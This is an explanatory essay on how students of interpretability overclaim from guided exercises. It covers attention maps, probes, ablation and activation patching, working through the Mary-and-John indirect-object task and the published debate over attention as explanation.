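# What students overclaim when they learn interpretability through guided exercises

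## What guided exercises measure and what counts as an overclaim

Interpretability is the study of which internal numbers in a trained neural network carry which information, and which parts of the network produce a given answer. Many people learn it through guided exercises, which are notebooks or worksheets with set steps leading to a result the author already knows. Each step yields a measurement, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the change in a model's output after the learner removes a component. When learners describe the measurement in words, they can easily claim more than it supports. To judge where that happens, you need to know roughly what a language model computes and what each kind of experiment records or changes.

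### A language model at work on one sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and scores every token in that vocabulary as a possible next token. GPT-2 small, an old model common in teaching notebooks, splits the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The model should continue with "Mary", who receives the apple, and not with "John", who gives it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced sentences of this form as a test case called indirect object identification. Such prompts are convenient because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the experimenter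 can vary names, places and objects in a controlled way.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so every position in the text carries a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one such step as

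h(new) = h(old) + a + f

where h is the residual stream at one position, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and f is what its feed-forward part adds. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Any of these intermediate numbers, for a particular input, is an activation.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all. At each position, a head assigns an attention weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the head then takes a transformed copy of the residual stream at each of those positions and adds the weighted average of the copies to the residual stream at the current position. On the Mary and John prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the last token,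 "to". That word alone contains no information about Mary, so attention heads have to carry the information about who is in the sentence to the final position.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, "Mary" has a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 13. The logit difference is 16 − 13 = 3, so the model gives "Mary" e³, or about 20 times, the probability of "John". A negative difference would mean the model favours "John". In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a teaching notebook for the TransformerLens software library, the average logit difference over eight prompts of this kind is 3.55. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts.

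The logit difference is deliberately narrow. Anything that raises or lowers both names' logits equally cancels out in the subtraction, which isolates the choice between the two names from other choices, such as whether to name a person at all or write "them". Rai and colleagues therefore generally recommend it over the raw probability. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of their examples, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. The logit difference still includes some effects unrelated to the task. The TransformerLens notebook reports that one fixed term in the model raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" in every sentence, so it runs each template twice, swapping the names' roles the second time.

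### Four things a learner does to the model

To make an attention map, the learner picks a head and plots its attention weights as a grid, without changing anything in the model. Each row is a position that receives information, and each column is a position the information may come from. On the Mary and John prompt, the map might show that the head puts 0.6 of its weight on "Mary" at the final "to".

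A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The learner runs many prompts through the model, saves the activations at one point, labels each prompt (say, by whether the giver is named first or second), and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the information is decodable at that point.

In an ablation, the learner removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The rest of the computation then runs as usual. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the component contributed to the answer, at least relative to that replacement.

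In activation patching, the learner runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one ending "Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The learner then copies one activation from the original run into the altered run. Suppose the logit difference, always taken as "Mary" minus "John", is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the altered one and 1.5 after the patch. The patch has then restored (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75 of the gap. Copying from the altered run into the original amounts to an ablation that uses a value from another input, so the terms "patching" and "ablation" overlap.

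### What a guided exercise looks like

ARENA, short for Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a widely used free curriculum. *I tried out "ARENA"* (Kaieda, 2026), a learner's log, outlines it as of August 2026. The interpretability chapter has 12 sets of exercises, which include building a transformer from scratch, linear probes and indirect object identification. Learners work in notebooks that run in a browser, with hints and published solutions. Kaieda notes that one set lets the learner reproduce a known result in which a small network's features settle into a regular pentagon. Kaieda got stuck mostly on the shapes of the arrays in the code and less on the mathematics. This is one person's experience, but it gives some idea of where learners spend their effort.

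The TransformerLens notebook takes the learner through indirect object identification. The learner checks that GPT-2 small can do the task, works out how much each layer and head adds directly to the logit difference, plots attention maps for the heads that add or subtract most, and patches activations between prompts. Finally, the learner compares the heads they found with the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The notebook's author promises to "skimp on rigour" in search of "suggestive evidence" and admits to "cheating somewhat, since I know the answer". By the end, the learner has measured a set of effects on eight prompts, and the fuller account of what each head does comes from the paper.

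University courses use the same format, sometimes leaving students to work out what a result shows. In Northeastern's *Week 1*, the first unit of a course on neural network internals, students reproduce a published observation about a model translating from French to Chinese. They apply the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the layers, a technique called the logit lens, and English words appear. The model might be translating by way of English, but the course offers two other explanations: the output matrix may simply favour English tokens, or the pattern may be an artefact of how the model splits text into tokens. Students then have to design experiments to distinguish the three explanations, because reproducing the plot, even perfectly, does not show which one is right.

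### Five claims of rising strength

Most conclusions that learners draw from such exercises amount to one of five claims, each needing its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | On the Mary and John prompt | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A probe can tell from an activation whether the giver is the person named first or second | Accuracy on prompts kept out of the probe's training, well above a suitable baseline |
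| The component affects the output here | Removing this head lowers the logit difference on these prompts | An ablation or a patch, with the replacement value stated |
| The model uses the information for this behaviour | Information about who is giving steers the answer towards "Mary" | A change to that information and little else, which moves the answer as predicted while matched control changes do not |
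| This is the mechanism | These heads, connected in this way, produce the answer | Tests that the named parts reproduce the behaviour and that nothing important is missing, plus a search for rival accounts |
| The mechanism holds on other inputs | The same heads do the same work for other names and sentence forms | The same tests on inputs that played no part in finding the mechanism |

The claims are ordered by how much they assert, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A head can affect the output even when no probe has decoded anything from it, and removing a head can change nothing even though information is decodable from it. Claims about "other inputs" also vary in strength, since new names in the same sentence template are a much smaller change than a new kind of sentence.

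*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning behind a ranking of this sort. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Association concerns whether A goes with B, intervention concerns whether changing A changes B, and the counterfactual concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. The paper's running example is refusal, when a model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but it does not follow that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the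 conditions tested. It does not follow that this is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new ways of tricking the model.

There is little dispute about what decodability shows. Ferrando and colleagues, whose primer is required reading in the Northeastern course, state that an accurate probe shows a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. There is less agreement about how to describe ablation. Rai and colleagues describe it as a way to find components that are necessary for a behaviour, whereas Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that an average effect over many prompts cannot establish. A learner can avoid the disagreement by reporting only the measured effect, for example that removing a head lowered the logit difference by 2 on the prompts tested.

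Calling something "the mechanism" also implies that it is the only one. A search for circuits shows that some set of components can produce the effect, but Joshi and colleagues point out that other sets may produce it equally well. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their own circuit: whether it performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it includes everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and whether it leaves out everything irrelevant (minimality). They report that the circuit failed the hardest versions of these tests.

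*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much the claims can differ in practice. The experiment used three language models with seven to eight billion parameters on short problems in arithmetic, dates, times and the like. In the model Qwen, zeroing a set of five heads cut the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, equivalent to dividing their probability by about 6.5. On other kinds of problem, the drop was at most 0.486. Probes could read the type of problem from heads selected in this way with 77 to 91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. A learner with these three results might well write that the head stores the instruction to add.

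Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt asking for addition into a matched prompt asking for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch between two prompts asking for the same operation raised it by 1.338. The activation carried something broad about the prompt, not addition in particular. No head's activation cleanly transferred the computation in any of the model and problem combinations that got the full test. Quirke notes that only about 8 of the 15 possible combinations got that test, and that a transferable instruction may exist in untested components. The result still shows that a component can matter, carry readable information and repair its own removal without doing what its label suggests.

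### Overclaiming, underclaiming and calibration

A student overclaims by making a stronger claim on evidence that supports only a weaker one. "The probe reached 95% accuracy, so the model uses the order of the names" and "patching this head restored the answer, so we have found the mechanism" are both overclaims. The conclusion may still be true, but the evidence given doesn't establish it. A student who has patched eight prompts and writes "my results show that these heads copy the name" may be repeating a well-supported finding, but the support is in someone else's paper. The student could instead write, without overclaiming, that the patching results agree with what Wang and colleagues found.

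Trained researchers use wording of this kind too. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that the wording of 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. This figure is uncertain, partly because a language model did the first round of coding, under human oversight. The share fell to 47% when the team stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 41.9% when the same model repeated the coding from a fixed prompt. The study measured wording, not whether the findings were wrong, and it covered only published papers, so it does not show how often students overclaim.

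Part of the trouble is that interpretability researchers have not agreed on what their verbs mean, most clearly "encodes". In their rules for coding papers, Joshi and colleagues treat "the model encodes X" as a claim of the strongest kind, on a level with "computes". But their checklist for authors, at the end of the same paper, lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of mere association. A student who picks up the word from a notebook cannot tell which meaning was intended. "Decodable" and "used" are plainer. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it, and used if changing it inside the network would change the behaviour under study.

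The opposite error is underclaiming. Bowman (2021) used the term in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* for research that portrays language models as less capable than they are. One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 demonstration that irrelevant sentences could fool reading-comprehension systems. Later authors cited it as a weakness of current systems in general, although by 2019 newer models had halved the error rate on the same test. Bowman argued that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave people badly prepared for what the systems can do. Bowman's examples concern what models can do, but students can also underclaim about how models work inside. A student who ablates a head on several hundred prompts, with sensible controls, and sees the logit difference collapse each time has a sound result, and would be underclaiming if they wrote that nothing can be concluded about the head.

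Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out to be true. About 80% of the claims a student makes with 80% confidence should hold up. Adding "may" to every sentence does not achieve this. "The head may encode the giver's name" is the same claim as "The head encodes the giver's name", stated with less confidence. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues coded hedged claims by the underlying claim. A calibrated student first chooses the claim that the experiment tested, for instance that the head affects the answer on these prompts, and can then often state it without a hedge.

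## Attention maps: when where a head looks is taken as the reason for an answer

An attention map is quick to make and easy to turn into an explanation. Suppose a learner plots a head on the Mary and John prompt, sees that it puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" from the final "to", and writes that the model answers "Mary" because this head attends to Mary. The map shows only attention weights, and whether the explanation is right also depends on what the head read from the "Mary" position and what later layers did with it.

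### Weight and contribution

In symbols, what a head adds at position i is

output(i) = Σ α(i, j) · f(x_j)

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight, x_j is the vector that enters the layer at position j, and f is the transformation that the head's matrices apply to x_j. We can loosely call f(x_j) the value vector, though f also includes the head's output matrix. An attention map plots α and leaves out f.

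Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head has two positions to draw on and gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At full weight, the first value vector would add 0.1 to the answer's score and the second would add 5. The contributions are then

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

so the position that is almost invisible on the map supplies about 85% of what the head adds. (This counts only what the head adds directly to the score, and not what later layers make of its output.)

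Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested how much the missing factor, the vector that each weight multiplies, matters in BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole passage at once. Using 992 sequences from Wikipedia, they compared each attention weight with the length of the weighted vector. The heads gave high weights to punctuation and to special markers, such as the separator between two paragraphs. These tokens contributed little when measured by the length of their weighted vectors, because high weights on them tended to go with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and the length of the vector before weighting was −0.69 for the separator. It was −0.06 for ordinary words, so there was almost no relationship between a word's weight and the length of its vector.

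Length is only a rough guide, since a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the answer or that counts against it. In the circuit for the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise the logit for that name, and others that attend to the same name and lower it. A learner who had only the two attention maps could not tell which heads raised the logit and which lowered it.

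### What sits at the attended position

The columns of an attention map are labelled with words, but a head in a late layer receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. By the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the vector at the second "John" includes whatever the first eight layers have added, some of it from earlier positions. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, some heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and mostly carry forward the information that this name has already appeared. Later heads then put less weight on "John", which helps the model answer "Mary". Someone who read only the column label would probably say that the earlier heads push the model towards "John".

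Heads also put much of their weight on positions that contribute almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to the marker that opens the text, a kind of token researchers call an attention sink. The pattern was stronger in larger models. About 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version gave the opening marker at least 0.8 of their weight on average, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

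One head in another model, Gemma 7B, suggests what the sink is for. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the marker's value vector was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so they can't all be zero, but weight placed on a token with a tiny value vector changes the output very little. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that when all the weight goes to the sink, the head adds exactly nothing only if the sink's value vector is zero.

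The first column isn't always empty, however. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes sinks whose value vectors act as a shared bias, adding the same thing to the output at every position. Rotating the heads' outputs towards the direction of that bias improved performance. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even when the special opening marker is removed. This depends on training, though. Barbero and colleagues found that in small models that had always seen the marker first, removing it abolished the sink and badly damaged the predictions. If a learner runs the Mary and John prompt without an opening marker, the sink will probably fall on "When", but that is no reason to think that "When" decides the answer.

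### The dispute over attention as explanation

Published researchers have also treated attention weights as reasons for a model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) listed several papers that did so, admitted that one of the two had done so before, and then tested the assumption. Their main model was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a running state. It read each text in both directions, then a single attention layer averaged the states and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks were classifying texts (film reviews, news, tweets about drug reactions, hospital discharge summaries), answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

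Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. If attention shows which words mattered, it should rank them in roughly the same order as these measures do. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. When they replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that handles each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This fits the point about mixed positions, because attention was a better guide to the words when each position held only its own word.

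Low agreement between attention and other importance measures might equally mean that the other measures are bad. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports the objection that such a comparison treats one method as nearly ideal, and cites later work in which many importance measures agreed poorly with one another. Jain and Wallace's data partly answer this objection, because gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, except on the sentence-pair task.

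In their other test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left everything else alone. For one negative film review, the model put the probability of a positive verdict at 0.01, with a high weight on "waste". They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum possible. The main exception was hospital patients whom the model classed as diabetic. For them, a few telltale words determined the prediction, and moving attention away from those words changed it.

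Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the inputs to the attention layer, rather than the original words, by importance. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision flipped. In the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence flipped the decision in about 9 to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with about 2 to 5% for a random sentence. The top weight therefore carried some information about importance, but in well over 80% of cases the model reached the same decision without the sentence it had weighted most, even though these texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence was often spread over several sentences,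 any one of which would have been enough.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the decision flipped. Removing them in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the texts where a gradient-based order needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered the texts where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which is a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

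### The reply, and two meanings of "explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters it learned together with all the others, so weights that an experimenter substitutes for a single text don't come from any actual model. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding a second one does not refute the first. They proposed four tests for recurrent classifiers.

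They tested whether the task needs attention at all by freezing the weights so that every word counted equally. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1) fell by less than 0.01. Adversarial weights prove little on such data because the model hardly depended on its attention. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied surprisingly little for short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

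Next they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and used them in a much simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, using them should not have helped the simpler model. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
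| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fourth test, in which they trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This addresses their complaint, because the odd weights now come from a real model. On film reviews, one of these adversarial models matched the original's F1 score with substantially different attention. But the adversarial models' attention couldn't differ from the original's as much as the text-by-text weights did without losing accuracy, and on three of the four datasets their weights guided the simple model poorly.

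The table shows that trained attention picks out words useful for the task, but I would not use it to explain why a model gave its answer.

It does not show that this model relied on those words, because a word can be a useful clue to the right label without being the one that led to this prediction.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, while a faithful one matches what the model computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some definitions require only plausibility, and under those definitions a second set of weights doesn't count against an explanation. If the explanation must be faithful, they grant that their own adversarial results are a reason for caution for anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation. A student who writes "because" about a model's internals is claiming faithfulness.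 Plausibility is poor evidence for that claim, since a map with a dark square on "Mary" looks right mainly because a person would look there too.

A more recent definition makes faithfulness easier to check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance. The scores have to predict how those interventions change the output, and the interventions have to put the model in states that its training covered. The second condition covers much of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to pasted-in weights. Under this definition, a student who calls an attention map faithful also has to say which changes it is supposed to predict, and how closely.

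### From recurrent networks to transformers

Neither side's experiments settle the question for a model like GPT-2. The networks in the dispute had one or two attention layers, and the experimenters tested only the last one, which fed directly into the classifier. GPT-2 small has far more attention layers, and the residual stream carries information past every head in them. Serrano and Smith said that the kind of attention used in transformers might behave differently. The task also matters. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite work in which equal weights badly damaged a translation model, while random weights barely affected text classifiers. A model can often classify a review well without its attention, so classifying reviews is a poor test of what attention does.

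Bastings and Filippova's main question was why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered would look at attention. Input-attribution methods, also known as saliency methods, exist for that purpose. A simple one multiplies the gradient for each input word by the vector that represents the word. This covers the whole computation from the input to the chosen output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. It takes one extra backward pass through the network and roughly a line of code, so convenience isn't much of a reason to prefer attention. They also pointed out that people were judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients themselves.

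This seems right for the question of which words mattered, but attribution can also mislead. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that deleting a word can change the output merely because the resulting input is unlike anything in training. Chaszczewicz recounts tests in which several attribution methods for images produced much the same picture for a network trained on random labels as for one trained on real labels. Attribution to input words also doesn't show what a particular head does, which learners often want to know. Bastings and Filippova call that a perfectly justified research goal, and an attention map is a sensible place to start.

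### Attention as evidence in current language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) is the closest study to a direct test in recent language models. Dangal and Shakya started from the idea that small words and punctuation help a model retain context by relaying it along the sentence. If this depends on the attention those tokens receive, more attention should help. So they added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four models, before the step that turns scores into weights. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%.

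GPT-2 and the smaller Llama 3.2 model showed no reliable improvement. Meta's OPT-1.3B did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, though only two runs support that. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through what the model has computed at their positions, not through the attention they receive. The null results don't fully support this conclusion. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, and applying the same change to every head could easily hide a benefit in a few of them.

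Another argument in the same paper isn't supported by its own figures. For each model, the paper compares how quickly average attention fades over distance and how well the model retrieves a name from earlier in the text. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by about 90% in the smaller Llama model and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and the models picked the right name over its three rivals in 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively. The paper presents this as the opposite of what fading attention would predict. But OPT, whose attention faded less, also retrieved better, as one would expect if attention mattered. Two models can't establish that it does, since they differ in many other ways. The mistake shows that researchers who criticise attention as evidence can also claim more than their figures support.

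Other recent work has found that attention weights can help predict the effect of removing or blocking part of the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how to combine the weights of all the heads to predict how removing a source from the prompt changes the output. Its predictions are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. For each stretch of generated text and each region of the picture, it averages the attention within each head, which gives 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It uses these numbers to estimate the effect of blocking that region.

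So attention does contain information about what matters, including in current models. But these methods learn from real removals which heads to count and how heavily. A student with only one head's map lacks that calibration and can't tell whether that head's weights predict anything.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known case where a striking attention pattern led to a well-supported mechanism. If a text contains token A followed by B, an induction head helps the model predict B when A appears again. A learner can see the pattern by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, the head attends to the position just after that token's first appearance, which produces a diagonal stripe on the attention map. Random tokens matter because in ordinary text the model might predict B just from knowing which words tend to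 follow A.

The stripe shows where the head puts its weight, but not whether the head copies what it finds there or how it finds the right place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) answered both questions in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* for small two-layer transformers with no feed-forward parts, working largely from the learned matrices. One set of matrices showed that the head copies, because attending to a token raises that token's logit. Another showed how the head finds the right place. A head in the first layer writes into each position which token came before it, and the induction head in the second layer searches for a position whose preceding token matches the current token. A single layer can't do this in the standard design, because the induction head can't search for the preceding token until an earlier layer has written it.

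Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked whether such heads explain why models predict later tokens in a long text better than early ones. They counted a head as an induction head only if it showed both the attention pattern and the copying. These heads appeared during training at about the same time as this ability improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement shifted accordingly. They also removed heads from small models and measured the damage. They described the evidence as causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, where they had not done the same removals.

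A student who reproduces the induction stripe in an attention map has completed only the first step of a long argument. The student can fairly report that the head has an induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Claiming that the head performs induction requires at least a check that its output favours the attended token. Claiming that the head is why the model continues the sequence correctly also requires an ablation or patching experiment.

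On the Mary and John prompt, the map by itself shows only that the head gives 0.6 of its weight at the final "to" to the position of "Mary". This exactly describes one step of the computation. Averaging over many such prompts shows how the head typically behaves on them, but neither the single map nor the average shows that the head affects the answer.

An attention map is more useful for ruling things out. Each contribution is a weight multiplied by a value vector, so a weight of 0.001 on "John" means that the head took almost nothing directly from that position, unless the value vector there was enormous. Information about John could still have reached the head through another position, so the student can't rule out John's influence altogether. A high weight doesn't put a similar limit on the contribution, and is best treated as a reason to measure the value vector next.

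## Probes: when decodable information is taken as information the model uses

An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it finds there. Learners usually investigate that with a probe. To find out whether GPT-2 small keeps track of who is giving the apple, they might save the residual stream at the final "to" after the sixth layer for 1,000 sentences of the Mary and John kind, half of them with the giver named first. The model's own weights stay frozen. The learner fits only the probe, typically a logistic regression:

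p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the saved activation, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a single number and p is the predicted probability that the giver was named first. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, part of the Northeastern course notes, suggests using 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. Since p depends on h only through w · h, the probe defines a direction in activation space, and sentences whose activations lie further along it get a higher p.

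If the probe does well on the test sentences, the learner may conclude that the model uses this information to choose "Mary". That conclusion could be wrong for three reasons. The probe may have computed the answer itself from simpler information in the activation, such as which words occurred where. It may have learned to detect a property that correlates with the label in this dataset. In an example from Bau Lab's tutorial, a probe for mentions of France has learned to detect "Paris". Or the activation may contain the information, but the model's answer doesn't depend on it. A probe might be able to count the vowels in a sentence, another of the tutorial's examples, but a language model probably doesn't use the count.

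### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for when a probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. They probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. Each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might be a 17 in every sentence. Because these tags have no basis in English, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

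| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to decode there.

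Teaching material often omits the detail that each word keeps its random label. Chowdhury and Bompilwar (2024), in *Probing*, a set of student notes from a Northeastern seminar, describe the control only as training with random labels, and so does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. If every example gets a fresh random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out data, however much it memorises, so every probe that does well on the real task looks selective. The "selectivity test" in Bau Lab's tutorial instead checks that a probe trained to detect past tense scores at chance on another concept, such as whether the sentence is negative. This can reveal that the probe detects a correlated property, but not that the probe has learned the task itself. A student who reports selectivity therefore has to state how they assigned the labels. The original method also needs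 adapting for the Mary and John prompt, because every activation comes from the same word, "to". One option is to give each pair of names a random label and keep it fixed across sentences.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this measure. It tested a probe built from prompts, which scored 74.5% on a control task for parts of speech. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since a probe can memorise a word's label only if the activation makes the word easy to recognise.

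### Simple probes or powerful ones

A more basic objection is that there is no reason to prefer simple probes at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the usual informal aim of probing, which is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a property T. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

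I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty an ideal reader would still have afterwards. A real probe is never better than the ideal reader, so its average error overestimates H(T | R) and underestimates the information. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

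The argument implies that BERT's activations hold no more information about parts of speech than the raw text does. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and computation can't add information about the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and took it as a reason to doubt whether probing is well-founded.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, yet only the plain text is of any use to a reader without the key. They proposed measuring the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Choosing the family then amounts to a hypothesis about the form the information takes. They also replaced the usual baseline. One probe gets the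 word's context-free vector B together with the activation φ, another gets B and a row of zeros, and the difference

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

shows what the activation adds to knowing the word. Measured this way, information about parts of speech persisted into deeper layers of the model RoBERTa than earlier comparisons had suggested.

The reply seems the better guide for a student of interpretability. Later layers can read an activation only in limited ways, so it matters whether the information is in a form they could use. But a successful linear probe shows only that later layers could use the information.

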